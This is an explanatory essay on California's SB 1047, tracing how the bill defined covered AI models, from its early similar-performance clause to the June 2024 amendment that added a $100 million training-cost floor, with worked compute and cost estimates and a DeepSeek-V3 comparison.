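# SB 1047's similar-performance clause and the $100 million training-cost floor that replaced it

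## What SB 1047 would have done and why its definition of a covered model mattered

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the Legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its sponsors, the outside organisations that promoted it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

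In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as a set of basic precautions for a handful of very large developers. It argued that California had to act because Congress was paralysed and the future of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was uncertain. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups.

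### Harms and duties

The bill addressed catastrophes, which its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), calls "critical harms." The term covers the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties. It also covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it. The same threshold applies when a model acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also count, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not.

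The weapons clause and the $500 million figure date from the first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). That version called a model's capacity to enable such harms a "hazardous capability", but only if the harms would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model.

In the final text, the duties began before training. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, have the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure, explain how the tests accounted for later modifications of the model, and describe the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full version on request. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's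 control, so it did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded.

Before releasing the model or using it commercially, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. After release, the developer would have had to submit yearly statements of compliance, undergo independent audits from 2026, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

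The Attorney General would have enforced these requirements through civil lawsuits. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for any later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

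Earlier versions of the bill would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' certifications and incident reports. Until June 2024, they also included a "limited duty exemption", which would have released developers from most duties if they could rule out hazardous capabilities.

### The gate

All of these duties depended on the term "covered model". The final text defines a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by sufficiently large fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on new data. A company whose models all fell outside the definition was not a developer under the Act and had none of a developer's duties, however dangerous its models were. A company with a covered model had to write the protocol, run the tests and pay the auditor even if the model was harmless.

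The bill's whistleblower protections also depended on the definition of a covered model. They applied only to employees of a covered model's developer or its contractors, though the danger an employee reported could come from any AI model, covered or not.

The bill would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters, whether or not they train models themselves, to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model and to assess whether the customer intended to do so. These duties, too, depended on the definition of a covered model, so changing a few words of it could have covered or exempted a whole class of companies without changing any duty in the bill.

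### Training compute and the 10^26 line

Every version of the definition started from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, through an enormous number of additions and multiplications. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Chips can also do some of the work in whole numbers, and the bill counted both "integer or floating-point operations." Its compute threshold was 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

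FLOP here means a total number of operations, although people often use the same letters for operations per second. The bill set its compute threshold as a total but defined a computing cluster by speed, as a set of connected machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real training runs fall short of that maximum and take longer.

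Compute is useful as a legal trigger because a developer can calculate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. This mattered for SB 1047 because the bill's first duties would have applied before training, when there was no finished model to test.

The choice of 10^26 operations matched federal policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required companies developing large models to report regularly to the federal government, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill used the same threshold. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's own *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) likewise put the threshold at roughly ten times the compute of any existing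 model. By Wiener's figures, none of the frontier models the Senate committee named (GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra) reached the threshold, and the bill was aimed at their successors. The European Union had set a comparable threshold of 10^25 in its AI Act.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee reports Wiener's reasoning for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. The average performance of AI models rises predictably with the compute used to train them. Safety tests by developers and independent auditors suggested that models at the time did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that substantially larger ones might. Without testing, nobody could rule out that the next generation would have them, so Wiener concluded that it was prudent to test models above the threshold before deployment.

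This is a good argument for a duty to test, but a weaker one for treating the threshold as a measure of danger. Wiener granted that compute predicts average performance better than it predicts performance on any individual task, and the capabilities the bill was concerned with, such as helping to build a weapon, are individual tasks. The threshold marks the limit of experience with existing models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations might be completely harmless.

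### Why a fixed number ages

The capabilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations change over time, partly because algorithmic progress lets a model reach a given performance with less training compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it unlikely that GPT-4-generation models could cause a critical harm. But it wrote that as training data became more useful and model architectures more carefully constructed, a model trained with 10^25 operations, too few to meet the threshold, might one day be able to.

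Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every year. Performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2025 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. After a little over three years, a developer could match the models that the bill was written for with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

As compute gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold that once covered only a few of the richest developers begins to cover ordinary ones. Senator Scott Wiener's office estimated that training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million. If the price of compute halves, a $100 million run costs $50 million, and smaller companies can afford it. The Assembly committee also suggested that in five years, rigorously testing 10^26 models might make no sense if models trained with 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29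 operations also existed.

People disagreed about how soon the compute threshold would become outdated. A coalition of industry associations that opposed the bill, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, told the Senate committee that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. Its forecast did not distinguish between two causes that require different fixes. A law needs a way to cover some models below the threshold if methods improve quickly, and a way to exempt some above it if compute quickly becomes cheaper. The first texts of SB 1047 included a clause that also covered models expected to perform like those above the threshold. From June 2024, the bill no longer had that clause, and it covered models above the threshold only if their training compute also cost more than $100 million.

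### The versions of the bill

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve printed versions of the bill between February and September 2024. The dates and votes below come from FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduced the bill. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also models that could be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models.
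- 20 March: Wiener's first amendments reworded the performance clause, making a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" the point of comparison. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysed this version for its hearing on 2 April.
- 16 April: The third amended print, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) of that date, shows "Models" replacing "Systems" in the title of the Act. The successive official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show another change made in April, when the "positive safety determination" of the first text became the limited duty exemption.
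- 5 June: The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, Wiener's own amendments then deleted the performance clause and added the $100 million cost floor, as the 5 June print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows.
- 20 June: This print contained the amendments that the Assembly privacy committee had approved on 18 June. They removed the limited duty exemption, set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models, and allowed the Frontier Model Division to change the compute thresholds from 2027, though not the cost floor. Another print, on 3 July, followed a vote in the Assembly Judiciary Committee and revised the enforcement provisions.
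- 19 and 22 August: Two more rounds of amendments followed a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 15 August. They abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave the task of updating the compute thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state administration. The standard for developers also changed, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a term that the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes as the most common standard in existing tort liability.
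- 28 and 29 August: The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoed the bill.

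## How the first texts covered models by performance, and why critics called this open-ended

Because the compute threshold would become outdated, the first texts of SB 1047 included a similar-performance clause, which also covered models below the threshold based on their expected performance. The clause's wording changed substantially only once, in March.

### The February wording

The California Legislature's February print of SB 1047 defined a covered model in two paragraphs, and a model had to satisfy only one. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and any model that could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance" on the benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. "Industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations" would determine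 which models met the performance test. The second paragraph added models that fell "below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but were "of otherwise similar general capability."

The second paragraph was presumably meant to stop a developer from escaping the law because its model did badly on one test. But the definition set no benchmark threshold, and its only number was a count of operations. Dean Ball, a state and local policy analyst, noticed this the week the bill was introduced. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), he called the paragraph "a bit baffling" and asked what the general capability was supposed to be similar to. He thought it might be sloppy drafting, but he could also imagine someone applying it to every general-purpose language model. The text doesn't state the comparison explicitly, but that reading is a stretch because the only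 models the definition offers for comparison are those above the compute threshold.

### What the March and April texts changed

Wiener's March amendments deleted the second paragraph and put the performance test in its own paragraph. The April versions of the bill kept that test word for word.

| | 7 February | 20 March | 8 and 16 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute route | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Same as February | More than 10^26 operations, in any year |
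| Performance route | A model reasonably expected to have "similar performance" | A model with enough training compute to be reasonably expected to have "similar or greater performance" | Same as March |
| Compared with | Implied: a model above the compute threshold | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Same as March |
| Benchmarks | Those commonly used to measure "performance" | Those commonly used to measure "general performance" | Same as March |
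| Who decides | Industry best practices and standard-setting organisations | Not stated | Not stated |

Under the February text's similar-performance clause, coverage depended only on how well a model was likely to perform. From March, it depended on whether the model's training compute was large enough to make that performance a reasonable expectation, which a developer could judge from the plan for the training run. A disappointing model could therefore be covered because its developer should have expected better, while a model that did unexpectedly well might not be.

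The March text used the phrase "in 2024" twice, with opposite effects. Read literally, the words limited the compute route to models trained in 2024, even though the bill had no urgency clause and so could not have taken effect before January 2025. A model trained in 2026 with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, would have been covered only through the performance route. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the words had been left in the compute route by accident during earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them, which he did in the California Legislature's print of 8 April.

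The words "in 2024" in the similar-performance clause fixed the standard of comparison at what 10^26 operations could achieve that year. As methods improved, ordinary developers would eventually reach that standard with far less compute. Without the year, the standard would have risen with those improvements, and the clause would have covered only developers who were unusually efficient for their day.

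### How far the compute could fall

Assume, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. After *t* months, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations takes

10^26 × 2^(−*t*/8) operations.

After two years and three halvings, the figure falls to 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the compute threshold. After forty months and five halvings, it is about 3 × 10^24, one thirty-second of the threshold.

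Will Rinehart's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024) cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra. At the assumed rate, a new training run as large as Gemini Ultra's would have reached the 2024 standard after eight months, and one as large as GPT-4's after about eighteen months.

Training costs would have fallen too. If a run at the threshold cost $100 million and the price of an operation never changed, a run matching its performance would cost $12.5 million after two years and about $3 million after forty months. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, published on a website promoting the bill, described the bill as applying to models above the threshold "and other models with similar capabilities", and stated that these would cost more than $100 million to train. That description was fair in early 2024, but it would have become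 less accurate every year for models covered by performance.

The calculation assumes that a model's performance comes from its own training compute. A small model can also gain performance by training on the outputs of a larger one, and so benefit from compute someone else has already used. Under the February text, such a model was covered if its expected performance was similar. The March wording left it unclear whether the model was covered. Its developer could argue that the performance came from the data, and that so little compute gave no reason to expect it. A prosecutor could answer that, with those data, that amount of compute was enough to expect high performance. The bill had no rule on whether to count the larger model's compute.

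It was also unclear whether the small model would count as a "derivative model", a category the bill exempted from most duties. Derivative models included modified and unmodified copies of another model but not "an entirely independently trained" one. A model trained from scratch on another model's outputs is not a copy, but is hard to call entirely independent.

### Choosing the benchmarks

In its March letter, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) quoted the clause and complained of "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice". The Senate Judiciary Committee defended the bill on several other points but agreed with this criticism. It found that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would determine which benchmarks were commonly used.

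The February text had partly answered this by referring to best practices and standard-setting organisations, though it named no organisation. The March amendments removed that reference. Wiener promised the committee that he would clarify which models the bill would cover in future, but the California Legislature's print of 16 April, two weeks after the hearing, still had the same clause.

The choice of benchmarks could decide whether a model was covered. Suppose a developer expected its model to beat the 2024 standard in mathematics and programming but fall well short in general knowledge. Whether its general performance was "similar" would depend on how many tests of each kind were used and how much weight each one got, and the clause specified neither.

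In April 2024 there was also no model to compare against, since by Wiener's figures none had yet reached the compute threshold. A developer would have had to estimate the likely scores of both its own planned model and a hypothetical one above the threshold. The clause also left unclear whether a poor model trained with 10^26 operations before the end of the year would set the standard, or whether the standard was the best performance such a run could have produced. The second reading makes more sense, since one company's failure should not bring the rest of the industry under the law.

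After the Senate passed the bill in May, Brian Chau wrote in his newsletter From the New World that the clause covered similar performance "on any of multiple unspecified benchmarks". The benchmarks were unspecified, but "any of" was inaccurate because the text referred to benchmarks of *general* performance, so an outstanding score on a single test should not have been enough. The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* was still calling the clause "nebulous" after the June amendments had removed it.

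Some opponents argued that developers could not apply the bill's tests before training. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, wrote in March that the bill demanded judgements before the capabilities of a model were "even truly knowable". It was criticising the safety determination that released a developer from most duties. The argument is persuasive there, but less so against the capability-equivalence clause, which depended only on general benchmark performance. Ball, though hostile to the bill, accepted that developers can forecast such scores with reasonable certainty before training, but thought they cannot forecast every specific capability.

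### Ever cheaper models

Critics also objected that the clause would reach smaller and smaller developers, an objection that even a clear list of benchmarks would not have answered. Ball argued that the bill would cover startups because it applied to equally capable models "regardless of the compute budget required to make them," whereas supporters of a high compute threshold had said it would confine regulation to companies able to afford it. He thought open-source developers were especially exposed, since much of their work is getting the same performance out of smaller models. His example was GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. By early 2024, new open models were matching or beating it almost weekly with a small fraction of its parameters.

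Chau made the same point about startups that stay below the compute threshold by being efficient. He also called the bill a "moving target", but he meant the compute threshold. The performance standard was fixed, and developers were getting closer to reaching it.

Rinehart, writing at the American Enterprise Institute in May, predicted "a cascading downward effect". He argued that once models above the threshold existed, any model that matched them on common benchmarks would be covered too, and he expected this to include the small language models Microsoft was developing. The prediction was premature for 2024, because those models would have had to match the general performance of a model trained with more compute than GPT-4, and a strong result on a few benchmarks would not have shown that. The effect was also not a true cascade, because the comparison was always with a 2024 model trained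 with more than 10^26 operations, so a model covered for its performance did not become a new standard for weaker ones. But Rinehart was right that coverage would extend downward, since with a fixed standard and improving methods, the amount of compute at which a model would be covered could only fall.

The bill's supporters intended this. The committee said the clause responded to concerns that more efficient training would soon make the compute threshold insufficient, and that it was meant to keep models powerful enough to cause critical harms covered by the law. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is no safer if it cost $3 million to train instead of $100 million, and it may be more dangerous because more people can afford to make one.

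Whether the clause was too broad therefore depended on how dangerous models at the 2024 standard would turn out to be, which nobody knew. If they could enable mass casualties, the law needed to cover the smaller companies that built them. If they were harmless, the clause would place duties on a growing number of developers for no benefit, and nothing in it would ever raise the standard. The coalition's forecast that the bill's thresholds would be obsolete within a year fits the second case. It is a weaker objection in the first, since the clause was meant to stop the compute threshold from becoming obsolete.

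### Performance as a measure of danger

The coalition also objected that the definition equated size with risk, which made it both "overly broad and too narrow", since smaller or less capable models can be much more dangerous than larger and more capable ones. This objection would have applied even if the clause had named benchmarks and set a standard that rose over time. In April, Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, also called the definition "extremely broad" in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He feared that it would cover many open-source models that posed little risk. He criticized the definition as a whole and did not single out the performance test.

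The limited duty exemption, which a developer could claim for a harmless model, addressed the criticism that the bill covered too much, but nothing in the bill addressed the criticism that it covered too little. A small model trained only on biological data might help someone make a weapon and still do poorly on tests of general performance. Neither its compute nor its benchmark scores would have brought it under the law.

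The dispute continued after the clause was deleted. In August, a coalition letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) criticised the bill for relying on "computing power and cost rather than capability". By then the bill no longer contained its only test of model performance, although opponents had never considered general performance the relevant kind of capability.

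### The limited duty exemption

The exemption, called a positive safety determination until April, was also supporters' main answer to the fear that the law would cover more and more models. To claim it, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model came close to a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and allowance for later modifications.

A developer could reach that judgement by testing the model after training, or by comparing it with a suitable reference model before training. To pass the comparison, the new model had to score lower than the reference on all relevant benchmarks and, by April, also have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model outside the law that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or a covered model that already had an exemption. The developer of the most capable model would do the expensive testing, and developers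 of less capable models could rely on the result.

Opponents often described this as a ban on training. The coalition argued that a developer had to prove its model safe before training it but could not prove that without training it, a "catch-22". The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected this reading. The bill required a developer only to determine *whether* it could rule out the danger. A developer that could not was free to train the model under safeguards, and the committee expected most developers to be in that position. The 16 April print settled the point by changing "shall determine" to "may determine", which made the exemption optional. Yet an 8 May coalition letter to senators, published by SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, still stated that the bill required a positive safety determination before training.

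The comparison was of limited use to a small developer. Suppose a company in 2026 plans a model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations and expects it to match the 2024 standard. A reference model outside the law would rarely help, because a model covered for its performance is by definition expected to outperform nearly all such models. The company would need to compare its model with a stronger one that already had an exemption. No such model would exist if the leading developers had found hazardous capabilities in their models or had chosen to work under the full duties.

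Even with a reference model available, the company's model had to score lower on *all* the relevant benchmarks. A model that was weaker overall but better at programming would fail the comparison, and its developer would have to adopt the safeguards and wait for test results. The lack of a list of benchmarks mattered more here than in the definition, because a single overlooked test could defeat the developer's claim that its model scored lower, and the developer had to certify the basis for that claim to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury.

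Ball overstated the risk in February by writing that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. Perjury in California requires wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so an honest misjudgement does not qualify. From March, the bill also treated a developer who had made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. But a company that discovered a hazardous capability six months after training would have missed the deadline, and the committee noted that an unreasonable determination gave no protection.

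Chau nevertheless saw a choice between risking a perjury charge and doing months or years of compliance work. The perjury risk was much less frightening than he made it sound, but a small company would probably still have wanted a lawyer before signing.

An exempt model also remained a covered model, so, as Rinehart pointed out, its developer would still have had to report safety incidents. The April text narrowed this duty. Developers of exempt models would no longer have had to report theft of the weights or failures of technical controls. They would still have had to report unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, and sustained unsafe behaviour by the model on its own if it materially increased the risk that such a capability would be used. A developer that sold access to a covered model would also have had to publish a uniform price schedule, whether or not the model was exempt. The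 company with the $12.5 million model could therefore have avoided the safety protocol and the yearly certifications, but would still have had to file a sworn statement, watch for incidents and publish its prices.

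## How the June 2024 amendment changed which models were covered

Wiener's amendments of 5 June deleted the similar-performance clause. In the California Legislature's print of that date, the bill covered a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the cost of that computing power "would exceed one hundred million dollars". The company with the $12.5 million model would therefore have had no duties. The earlier texts covered a model that met either the computing-power test or the similar-performance test. The June text kept the first test and added the cost floor as a further requirement, so it covered no model that the April text had left out.

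### How to count the cost

The cost floor counted only computing power, not salaries, data or buildings. The developer had to value the compute at "average market prices of cloud compute", whatever it had actually paid for its chips, so a company that owned its data centres or had negotiated a steep discount used the same prices as one renting at the going rate. The developer calculated the cost itself, but its assessment had to be reasonable. From 2026 the $100 million would rise each year with California's consumer price index. At 3 percent inflation, five adjustments would bring it to about $116 million.

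The 5 June text called for an assessment "at the time of training", which is ambiguous for a run that lasts months. If a planned run would cost $105 million at first-day prices and $95 million at last-day prices, the developer could not be sure whether it exceeded the $100 million floor. The amendments that the Assembly privacy committee approved on 18 June specified prices at the start of training. This suited the bill because its first duties applied before training began. While prices were falling, it also gave a higher cost than using later prices.

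The bill did not explain how to get from the price of renting a chip to the price of a quantity of computing power. A calculation in Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) gives an idea of how much this mattered. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed Nvidia H100 chips that could perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second, ran at 40 percent of that speed in practice, and cost $2 an hour:

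- 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour
- 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) = 34.7 million chip-hours
- 34.7 million × $2 = $69.4 million

Clark estimated a cost of $119 million using the older A100 chips, at 80 cents an hour and 60 percent efficiency. A run just above the compute threshold would therefore have exceeded the $100 million floor at A100 prices but not at H100 prices. The developer presumably had to average prices across the market, but the bill didn't specify which chips or what length of rental contract to use.

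Clark also multiplied the H100 figure by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which brought it to $104 million. The bill did not specify whether such waste counted. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that laws of this kind should count all the money and compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including discarded branches, because developers will otherwise find ways to leave things out. Under that rule, the extra operations would have counted towards both the cost and compute tests, and Clark's $104 million run would have totalled 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

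Estimates of what 10^26 operations cost differed accordingly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) used $70 million for the final training run alone. The law firm Foley & Lardner, analysing the July text, estimated roughly $100 million, and Wiener's office had said more than that. If the $70 million figure was right, the floor exempted models just above the compute threshold from the day it entered the bill, but if Wiener's office was right, it exempted none at first.

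### The effective threshold

Let *C* be a model's training compute and *p* the market price of one operation in dollars. The June definition covered the model if *C* was greater than 10^26 and *pC* was greater than $100 million. The two conditions amount to one:

*C* > max(10^26, $100 million / *p*)

The right-hand side is the effective threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, then *p* is 7 × 10^−19 dollars per operation and the effective threshold is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If they cost $50 million, the effective threshold is 2 × 10^26. If they cost $150 million, a run reaches the cost floor at 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the compute threshold, so the effective threshold is 10^26.

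Since the price of computing tends to fall, the amount of computing needed to reach the $100 million floor would tend to rise, and the inflation adjustment would raise it slightly more. A company would therefore not come under the law merely because chips had become cheaper. But the new definition did not account for better training methods, which the similar-performance clause had been meant to address.

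### Four invented models

The table applies the April and June definitions to four invented models. The developers of Models C and D could reasonably expect them to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Model | Training compute | Cost at market prices | April definition | June definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $150 million | Covered by compute | Covered |
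| B | 1.2 × 10^26 | $80 million | Covered by compute | Not covered: too cheap |
| C | 2 × 10^25 | $15 million | Covered by performance | Not covered: fails both tests |
| D | 3 × 10^24 | About $2 million | Covered by performance | Not covered: fails both tests |

Model B would have used more than twice the estimated compute of Gemini Ultra, the largest run Foley & Lardner knew of, and it is exempt only because chip prices keep its training cost under $100 million. If 10^26 operations had cost $100 million, the same run would have cost $120 million and the law would have applied. Critics of the bill's first versions had worried about the developers of efficient models like C and D. Even a large change in prices would not make these covered models again, because they are also far below the compute threshold.

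The June definition was much easier to apply because a developer no longer had to choose benchmarks or guess how a hypothetical model would score on them. The developer needed to know the number of operations used in training and the training cost, and uncertainty about the cost mattered only if it was close to $100 million.

### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024, three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a real model that resembled model D. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an estimated cost of $5,576,000. The training used about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, according to the scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). That is about one thirty-fourth of the compute threshold, and the estimated cost is about one eighteenth of the cost floor.

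The June definition would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, even though the published figures are incomplete. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) points out that a developer also has to pay for experiments, data and staff, and Casper and colleagues object that the usual figure of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3. But data and salaries would not have counted towards the floor, and the omitted computing would have had to be more than thirty times as large as the published run to bring V3 over the compute threshold.

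It is much less clear whether the April definition would have covered V3. Willison judged it comparable to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and called it "frontier-class" by the standard of 2024. But the clause's standard was a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and none of V3's usual rivals is known to have used that many. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish the compute behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many chip-hours as V3, which would be only about 3 × 10^25 operations if both models averaged the same number per chip-hour.

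The choice of benchmarks would have mattered too. V3 scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on competition mathematics and programming, but lower on graduate-level science questions and repairing real software.

Many people compared V3 with GPT-4o, which dated from May 2024, and SemiAnalysis observed that a newer model should be expected to match an older one with less compute. If such savings are routine, a definition based on compute and cost will regularly miss models as capable as those it covered a year or two earlier.

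The figures for V3 also show how much a cost estimate depends on efficiency, and the bill did not specify whether a developer should assume its own efficiency or a typical one. DeepSeek assumed $2 per chip-hour, as Clark did, but V3's training averaged only about 1.04 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, little more than a third of Clark's figure. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $190 million instead of $69 million. If developers used their own efficiency, a less efficient developer would have reached the floor with fewer operations.

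### A law that would loosen over time

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, objected to the change at once. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), he wrote that he was dismayed to see "and" in place of "or", and that the 10^26 requirement was in effect "dead". He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million within the year, if it had not already, after which only the dollar figure would matter. He wrote that the law, which previously would have strengthened over time, would now weaken further.

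He had two causes in mind, cheaper compute and better methods. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $70 million in 2024, that the price halves every two years, and that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. By 2026, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 operations, which would be the effective threshold. A model just below it would perform like a 2024 model trained with eight times as much compute, or 2.3 × 10^27 operations. Under the same assumptions, the April definition would by then have covered models trained with at least 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

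Mowshowitz also conceded that the change might not matter much in practice, because the largest models would soon use far more compute than $100 million could buy. A company that spent less than that in 2026 would be following others that had already trained bigger models. It could probably have claimed the limited duty exemption under the old text, so falling outside the definition would save it only a little paperwork.

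That reasoning depended on the exemption, which the Assembly privacy committee removed less than two weeks later. After that, a developer had the full duties if it was just above the effective threshold and none if it was just below.

The concession also depends on the assumption that the leading models turn out to be harmless. Suppose a large company trains a model for $500 million and finds that it can help people build biological weapons, so the law requires the company to take precautions. If methods improve at the rate assumed above, another company can match that model two years later for about $62 million, even if the price of compute has not changed. The April text would have covered the second model, but the June text does not require the company to test it, even though everyone now has reason to think it is dangerous. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*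 (2024) reported a similar complaint from supporters of regulation, who thought the amendment weakened the bill's intent and longevity.

The Assembly privacy committee acknowledged that the Legislature might have to change the floor if the cost of training a 10^26 model fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harms. The committee treated the lower cost as a future possibility, but by Clark's estimate it was already below $100 million in March.

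### The power to reset the compute threshold

To keep the compute threshold from becoming outdated, the committee let a state body update it. The Frontier Model Division was to issue a new figure by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, based on technical developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. In August this task passed to the Government Operations Agency. The text that the California Legislature passed also required the agency to consider how much compute had been used to train models already identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, along with federal thresholds and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. The new figure needed approval from the Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member body with seats for each of those three groups and for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. If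 the agency missed the deadline, the 10^26 threshold would continue to apply.

Neither body could touch the $100 million. With *T* as the agency's figure, the effective threshold from 2027 would have been

max(*T*, $100 million / *p*).

If 10^26 operations cost $35 million by then, the second term is 2.9 × 10^26. Raising *T* to 10^27 would exempt every model between 2.9 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations, while lowering it to 10^25 would cover no additional model. In his later *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz was very confident that the price of 10^26 operations would be below $100 million by 2027, and he concluded that the agency could raise the thresholds but not lower them. He was right about the effect, although formally the agency could have set any number it could justify.

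The agency could therefore raise the threshold if models trained with 10^26 operations proved harmless, but it could not extend the law to a dangerous model trained with 10^25, even though the committee had given both possibilities as reasons for its amendment. Heim and Koessler estimated that such a model cost about $7 million to train, so it would have fallen below the $100 million floor whatever the agency did. It would have stayed outside the law even if California had adopted the European Union's threshold of 10^25 as an accepted international standard.

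Casper and colleagues recommend instead that a cost threshold and a compute threshold each trigger the law independently. A developer then gains little by keeping only one of them low, for example by paying people to write training data, which costs more money but uses less compute than generating it by machine. Under SB 1047, a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either threshold. Changing "and" back to "or" would not have been enough to follow their advice, because the bill calculated cost by multiplying the operation count by a price, which left out money spent on human writers.

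### Fine-tuned models

The bill also had to settle who was responsible when one company further trained another's model. Under the earlier texts, a modified copy counted as a derivative model, apparently no matter how extensive the changes were. Mowshowitz had considered this the bill's biggest fault, because a developer that released its weights openly might have been held responsible for very different models that others later built on them.

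Under the 5 June text, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative model, and responsibility for it passed to the company that had done the fine-tuning. A developer that made fine-tuning possible had to give others enough information to work out that threshold.

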